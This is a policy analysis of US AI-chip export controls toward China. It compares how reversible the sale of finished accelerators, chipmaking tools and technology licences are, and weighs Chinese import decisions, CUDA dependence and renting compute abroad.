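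Learning to build chipmaking tools is different from learning to use them. A fab engineer may know which settings make an etching machine work well without knowing how to make its pumps, valves or power supplies. Using imported machines does not seem to be enough to learn how to copy them. Chinese fabs have used foreign tools for decades, but in 2023 Chinese toolmakers still had only 9.6% of their home market by CSIS's count, or 15% by an estimate from the research firm Bernstein, and 3.2% of the world market.

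China's progress towards its own targets fits this pattern. In 2024 Bernstein expected China to beat its 2025 goals for designing and manufacturing chips, but thought it might miss those for chipmaking equipment and materials. One equipment goal was for Chinese companies to supply 30% of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre processes. Chinese companies have used foreign design software and equipment to become good at designing and making chips, but they are not nearly as good at making the equipment.

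Chinese toolmakers probably gained more from direct foreign help than from contact through fabs. Before October 2022, foreign companies could generally sell them important components and expert advice, which they used to improve their machines. CSIS thinks the loss of this help, as well as the rush to buy foreign tools, could explain why the toolmakers' research spending has grown more slowly since 2021.

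Imported tools also help Chinese toolmakers by giving them somewhere to test their machines. A fab with a working line can replace one foreign machine with a Chinese one and compare the wafers. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began a programme to remove American technology from its production, with more than 800 people from the company and its suppliers working on it full time. YMTC was not yet subject to significant American controls, but feared it would be. From using foreign tools, it would have known what the Chinese ones had to do.

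Other industries show how far this kind of learning can go. Chinese companies faced no American controls in solar power and came to dominate both solar cells and the machines that make them. Tesla's Shanghai car factory now gets over 95% of its parts in China, and many of its suppliers also serve its Chinese rivals. CSIS attributes the slower progress in chipmaking tools to their much greater complexity. That complexity would slow copying but not prevent it, and simpler tools such as etching machines should be easier to copy than scanners.

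Market share will be a less reliable measure of this learning in future. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Those suppliers' share could therefore rise quickly even if their machines hardly improved.

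## Is relief confined to finished chips easier to reverse?

A government can stop sales of chips, machines and expertise on the same day, but it can't undo what the buyer has already gained from each. Which is easier to reverse depends on how much of each the buyer gets, when the cut-off comes and how fast the rest of the world is growing.

### Three packages after a cut-off

Suppose a supplier provides a country with one of three packages, then ends all sales and support. The packages are a batch of finished accelerators, the tools for a fab that makes them, and a technology licence with training, in which foreign engineers hand over a design or process and teach local engineers to use it. In the table, 1% of the chips fail each year, world capacity doubles yearly, and the fab takes two years to start up.

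| | Finished chips | Tools | Licence with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | Deliveries, repairs by the maker, perhaps software updates | Deliveries, spare parts, visits by the toolmaker's engineers | Later versions, help from the licensor's engineers |
| Left after 1 year | 99% of the chips, with half their original share of world capacity | A line that makes nothing yet | Files and trained engineers, but perhaps no product |
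| After 3 years | 97% of the chips, 12% of the share | A working line, if local engineers can finish and maintain it | A first product and some skill in changing the design |
| After 5 years | 95% of the chips, 3% of the share | The line and three years' output | Improved versions, several generations behind foreign rivals |
| After 10 years | Obsolete chips, and whatever the owner gained by using them | The line and eight years' output, or a store of spare parts | The skill, which the country might by then have acquired alone |
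| What would shorten this | Wear, loss of software support, better domestic chips | Lack of servicing, parts or memory; equally good domestic tools | A cut-off before the first product, a halt in production, a change of process |

Reversing relief on tools works best before the fab is running, as the contrast between Fujian Jinhua and SMIC suggests. A licence is also best withdrawn early, since Hygon already had a product on sale when AMD's help ended. Finished chips offer no such early period, because a batch is most valuable on the day it arrives.

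Ending sales doesn't recover chips already delivered, and conditions on how the buyer may use them don't make them much easier to take back. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls the H200 licensing requirements difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) describes procurement records showing that a blacklisted university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026.

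### 900,000 chips or a fab

Suppose the first package is 900,000 accelerators, slightly more than BIS approved for China, and the second is the tools for a line that makes the equivalent of 300,000 a year once it is running. If no chips fail, the line catches up after

2 + (900,000 ÷ 300,000) = 5 years.

Suppose the licence lets an existing line make 150,000 more accelerators a year, starting after one year, and that the country's engineers would have reached the same output without it by year five. World capacity starts at 52 million H100-equivalents, the estimate for the end of 2026, and doubles every year.

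| Years after the cut-off | World capacity | Imported chips | Chips made with imported tools | Extra chips from the licence | Imported chips' share | Tools' share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 52 million | 900,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.7% | 0 |
| 1 | 104 million | 900,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.9% | 0 |
| 3 | 416 million | 900,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 0.2% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 1.7 billion | 900,000 | 900,000 | 600,000 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
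| 10 | 53 billion | 900,000 | 2.4 million | 600,000 | 0.002% | 0.005% |

By the time the line catches up, the world has 32 times as much capacity as at the start. The line's output stays below 0.08% of world capacity, less than a twentieth of the share that the imported chips had on arrival. Its share peaks about three and a half years after the cut-off and then declines, even if every machine still works perfectly.

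The long life of chipmaking tools doesn't by itself make them worse to release than chips. A machine that makes the same number of chips every year for 30 years adds to a total that grows more slowly than the rest of the world's. The tools also take longer to catch up in total computation. Their chips need about nine and a half years to match the imported chips, which have been running since the start.

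The licence does worst in the table because the country would soon have learned the same things on its own. If the country would never have learned them, the licence would add 1.35 million chips by year ten. Unlike a machine, which works in only one fab, a process recipe can work in every fab with suitable equipment. If the country already had four such lines, the licence would add 600,000 chips a year and overtake the imported chips after two and a half years. A licence is therefore most dangerous when the country receiving it has plenty of tools but uses them badly.

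### When a fab becomes the bigger risk

The fab's later output matters more if capacity elsewhere grows more slowly. If world capacity grew 1.2-fold a year, chips made with the tools would account for 0.75% of it after ten years and the imported chips for 0.28%. Each package provides as many chips as before, but the tools now overtake the imports while both shares are still large enough to matter. An international agreement that slowed AI chip production could have this effect, so offering tools to persuade a country to join one would be particularly risky.

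World growth also gives no protection if the danger threshold is fixed. Suppose the supplier fears a task that needs 1.5 million accelerators, however many other countries have. The imported chips alone would never be enough, while the line would have made that many after seven years. But if the task needs 500,000, the imported chips are enough on the first day, while the line takes more than three and a half years to make that many.

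Better algorithms favour the imported chips here. If each chip became three times as productive every year, 900,000 chips would do as much after five years as

900,000 × 3⁵ ≈ 219 million

chips could at the start, more than four times the world's capacity at the end of 2026. The country would reach any task smaller than that sooner with the imported chips than with the tools. A fixed threshold therefore makes tools the greater danger only if the task is enormous or algorithms improve slowly.

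The strongest reason to worry about tools is that the recipient may learn to expand production. If the line's output grew by half every year, it would overtake the imported chips after about four years and reach a total of 14.8 million by year ten. If output doubled every year, as world capacity does in the example, the line's share of that capacity would level off at about 0.14% instead of shrinking toward zero.

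Output from a single production line can't keep growing like that. Raising the yield from 30% to 80% produces 2.7 times as many good chips, but after that there is little left to gain. To keep expanding, China needs more machines, and after a cut-off it has to build them itself. Chinese companies have been much slower to learn toolmaking than to learn to run fabs, so this kind of growth is unlikely for now. It would become much more likely if Chinese toolmakers got the components and practice they lack from imported machines.

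### What would reverse the ranking

In the basic example, the tools leave more chips than the imports do after ten years. That result is sensitive to several assumptions:

| Change to the example | Imported chips | Extra chips from the tools by year ten | Tools overtake after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 900,000 | 2.4 million | 5 years |
| Far fewer chips arrive | 50,000 | 2.4 million | 2.2 years |
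| All the chips that companies applied to sell arrive | 3.4 million | 2.4 million | 13.3 years |
| The line's output falls by 20% a year | 900,000 | 1.2 million | 6.1 years |
| The line's output falls by a third a year | 900,000 | 860,000 | never |
| The country would have had an equal line of its own by year four | 900,000 | 600,000 | never |

The number of chips matters at least as much as how long they last. In the most extreme of its nine scenarios for sales of the B30A, the reduced Blackwell chip, IFP assumed that China would buy 45% of the AI chips American companies produced in 2026. China would then add 1.1 times as much new computing capacity as the United States. On IFP's production figures, China's purchases would come to nearly 12 million H100-equivalents, and the production line in the example would need about 41 years to match them. At the other extreme, if only tens of thousands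 of H200s have reached the mainland, almost any working fab would overtake them within months of starting.

If the decisive period for AI is only two years away, any quantity of chips is a greater risk than the tools, because the production line won't have made any chips by then. If the period could come after either two years or ten, the earlier break-even calculation can be repeated for this larger fab. Chips and tools are then equally risky when the chance of the two-year date is 73%, up from 62%.

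Relief that covers tools is easier to reverse when the tools depend on their maker for servicing. If the line's output fell by a third every year after servicing ended, it would never make more than 900,000 chips in total. The line eventually overtakes the imports only if its output falls more slowly than that. Even a decline of 20% a year, which would be fast for machines that often last 30 years, delays that point by only about a year. A government that relies on withdrawing servicing therefore needs the machines to deteriorate very quickly, or has to act before the fab starts.

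China's own progress with tools could matter more. If China would have built an equal line by year five anyway, imported tools add no more than 900,000 chips. The UBS forecast implies that Chinese immersion scanners could be making chips in quantity between 2029 and 2032, two to six years after the end of 2026, so it doesn't settle whether imported tools would ever overtake imported chips. If analysts who expect little progress for ten years are right, releasing tools is clearly worse than releasing chips.

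All this assumes that the fab can get enough memory. If it can't, the tools to hold back are the ones for making HBM.

### Would chip sales hold back Chinese production?

So far the imported chips have only added to what the country makes itself. Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that sales keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). People who take this view say that every order for an Nvidia chip is one that Huawei doesn't get, which leaves Huawei with less money and less practice to expand. If they are right, selling chips slows the growth of China's chip industry, and no later cut-off could reverse that growth.

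Imports would have to reduce Chinese chip output substantially to offset the capacity they add. If China imported 900,000 H100-equivalents, the imports would have to reduce Chinese output by an average of 180,000 H100-equivalents a year to leave China with no more capacity after five years than it would have had without them. That is about a fifth of what Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Imports can take sales from Huawei only if it has chips to spare, and it didn't seem to have any. A customer that buys every Ascend it can get and then buys H200s as well doesn't reduce Huawei's sales. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 accelerators, far short of Chinese demand. IFP made the same argument against selling the B30A.

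Sales of American chips could still harm Chinese chipmaking over a longer period, because investors might not fund a new fab if they expected American chips to take its customers. IFP replies that the Chinese government can create demand for domestic chips, for example by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. China has also put large sums of public money into chipmaking for reasons that have little to do with short-term sales.

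### What China did when it could buy

Events since 2025 mostly support the critics. In 2025 Chinese regulators stopped companies from buying the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, two weaker chips Nvidia designed for China. IFP predicted that such bans would be short-lived because Chinese chipmakers couldn't meet demand. President Trump allowed sales of the much better H200 in December 2025, but in May 2026 Nvidia still had no revenue from the chip in China, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

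By July the shortage of computing power had persuaded Beijing to let some H200s in. Companies had to say how many they needed and why, and the total might be less than 200,000. Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*, reported that this total was less than half of what they had requested. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?* thought the government wanted to ease a training bottleneck temporarily and still aimed for self-sufficiency.

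The August approvals were smaller still. ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

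IFP was therefore right that the shortage would force Beijing to relent, but Beijing gave up much less than IFP expected. Beijing delayed partly because it feared that a flood of American chips would hold back the domestic industry. It apparently agrees with Huang that unlimited sales would hurt Huawei, so it doesn't allow them. It can let in enough chips to meet the demand that Huawei can't, and reduce the number as Huawei's output grows.

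Nvidia has lost most of its Chinese market in the meantime. Huang told the Associated Press that it had about 95% before the export controls (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). In the first half of 2026, it had 34% and Huawei had 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei's Eric Xu has since said that Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Xu has an obvious interest in claiming this, and Huang's 95% may not measure the same market as IDC's figures.

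These numbers give some support to people who blame the controls. Kumar (2025), in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, argues that the controls made chips a matter of national pride and set off a wave of Chinese investment. Even if that is true, new sales would not necessarily undo the damage. Kumar doubts that the United States would ever regain its market share if it lifted the controls.

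The market shares can't show what would have happened without the controls either. China was already trying to replace foreign chips before 2022, and Huawei's production capacity has limited its sales. Without the controls, Nvidia might have kept a much larger share while Huawei still sold every chip it produced.

### Does Nvidia's software lock customers in?

Dependence could also come from software. Developers have spent nearly two decades building tools and libraries for CUDA, which runs only on Nvidia's chips, so moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. In 2024, Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware, according to AI Frontiers.

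Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares an AI chip to a generator. The manufacturer doesn't control what the owner powers with it, and the owner can later replace it with another brand. Anthropic moved most of its computing from Nvidia's chips to Amazon's and Google's, and Google trains its own models on its TPUs. If American companies could switch without political pressure, Chinese companies, which are under a good deal of it, should be able to switch too.

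The comparison is a bit too favourable. Anthropic and Google moved to chips that were about as good and easy to get in large numbers, while a Chinese company would have to move to chips that are worse and scarce. Huawei itself doesn't plan to have a chip that matches the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Still, the switch has begun. DeepSeek has adapted its models to Huawei's chips, and in September 2026 Huawei said that outside developers would help run its alternative to CUDA as an open-source project. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry expert interviewed in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), expects Nvidia to face tougher competition as more software runs on Chinese chips, even if Washington relaxes its rules.

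Making relief easy to reverse also makes Chinese developers less likely to depend on Nvidia's chips. A developer will commit to Nvidia only if it expects to keep getting them. If Washington can end sales whenever it likes, a sensible developer will keep its software working on Huawei's chips as well. The 2026 relief gave developers little reason to feel secure, because Nvidia stopped shipping within a year even though it still had American permission (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

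Once Huawei can make enough chips as good as the H200, imports would be most likely to take customers from it, but Beijing would also find it easiest to do without them. The dependence argument would be much stronger if China had promised to leave its market open and had reason to keep that promise after its own chips caught up.

### Renting instead of selling

A supplier could also keep the 900,000 accelerators in data centres abroad and rent them to the customer over the internet. When the supplier ends the service, the customer loses access to all of them at once, whereas a stock it owned would shrink by about 1% a year. The supplier can then rent the same chips to somebody else.

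Chinese companies already rent a lot of American computing power. ByteDance and Alibaba use large numbers of chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-east Asia, according to AI Frontiers. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how, after the 2022 controls, the speech-recognition company iFlyTek got access to A100s through cloud providers and other intermediaries.

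AI Frontiers and Just Security both favor renting chips over selling them. A cloud company can check who its customers are, watch for very large training runs and stop any that break the rules. It also earns money for as long as the contract lasts. When chips are scarce, it can credibly threaten to end a contract because it can easily find another customer. Even the six-year-old A100s that Ornn tracks were 90% rented in September 2026.

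A customer that rents chips can still keep the models it trains on them. A company that rented 75,000 H200s for about 195 days could train a model the size of Grok 4 and download the weights before the contract ended. A supplier could prevent this by selling access to an American model instead of to the chips, since the customer would never get the weights. But Chinese companies that want to build their own models would have little use for that.

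A rented chip is also as useful as one the customer owns until the supplier cuts off access. If AI's decisive period is very close, renting reduces the risk only if the supplier notices in time and acts quickly. Even during a 90-day notice period, the time the November 2026 rule gives existing operators to get a licence, 75,000 H200s could do almost half of the Grok 4 run.

How quickly Washington can end the service depends on who owns the data centre and where it is. An operator in the United States has to obey an American order. A foreign operator might refuse, and Washington's main threat would be to cut off its supply of new chips. According to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the Commerce Department could also punish countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new licence rules. Smugglers could also take the chips from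 the data centre to China, which would make the lease as hard to reverse as a sale.

An operator that gets most of its income from Chinese customers has the most reason to resist. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia has told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Each provider would then lose more from a ban on buying Nvidia's chips than from losing its Chinese customers, though a provider at 51% would still lose 49% of its revenue if those customers left.

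The November rule covers new shipments, and Morrison Foerster explains that it also applies when a data centre that imported chips for a permitted use later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold of about 760 H100-equivalents. Data centres that work together count as one, so a large training run would exceed the limit even if it were split across several sites, because its chips have to keep exchanging results.

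Running a finished model is easier to split across sites than training one. A hundred unconnected data centres just under the threshold could together provide about 76,000 H100-equivalents, and each would apparently comply with the rule. Even a single site with 760 H100s could, at the speeds assumed earlier, complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 38 days. That is the largest run the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Somebody will have to check that these customers use the chips for recommendations, because the same chips can train a language model.

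Washington now restricts renting, but it could also use rentals to offer China some computing power while keeping the option of withdrawing it. Cutting off access to H200s in an American data centre would be much easier than taking back H200s in Shanghai. China might refuse the offer because renting chips would leave it more dependent than owning them.
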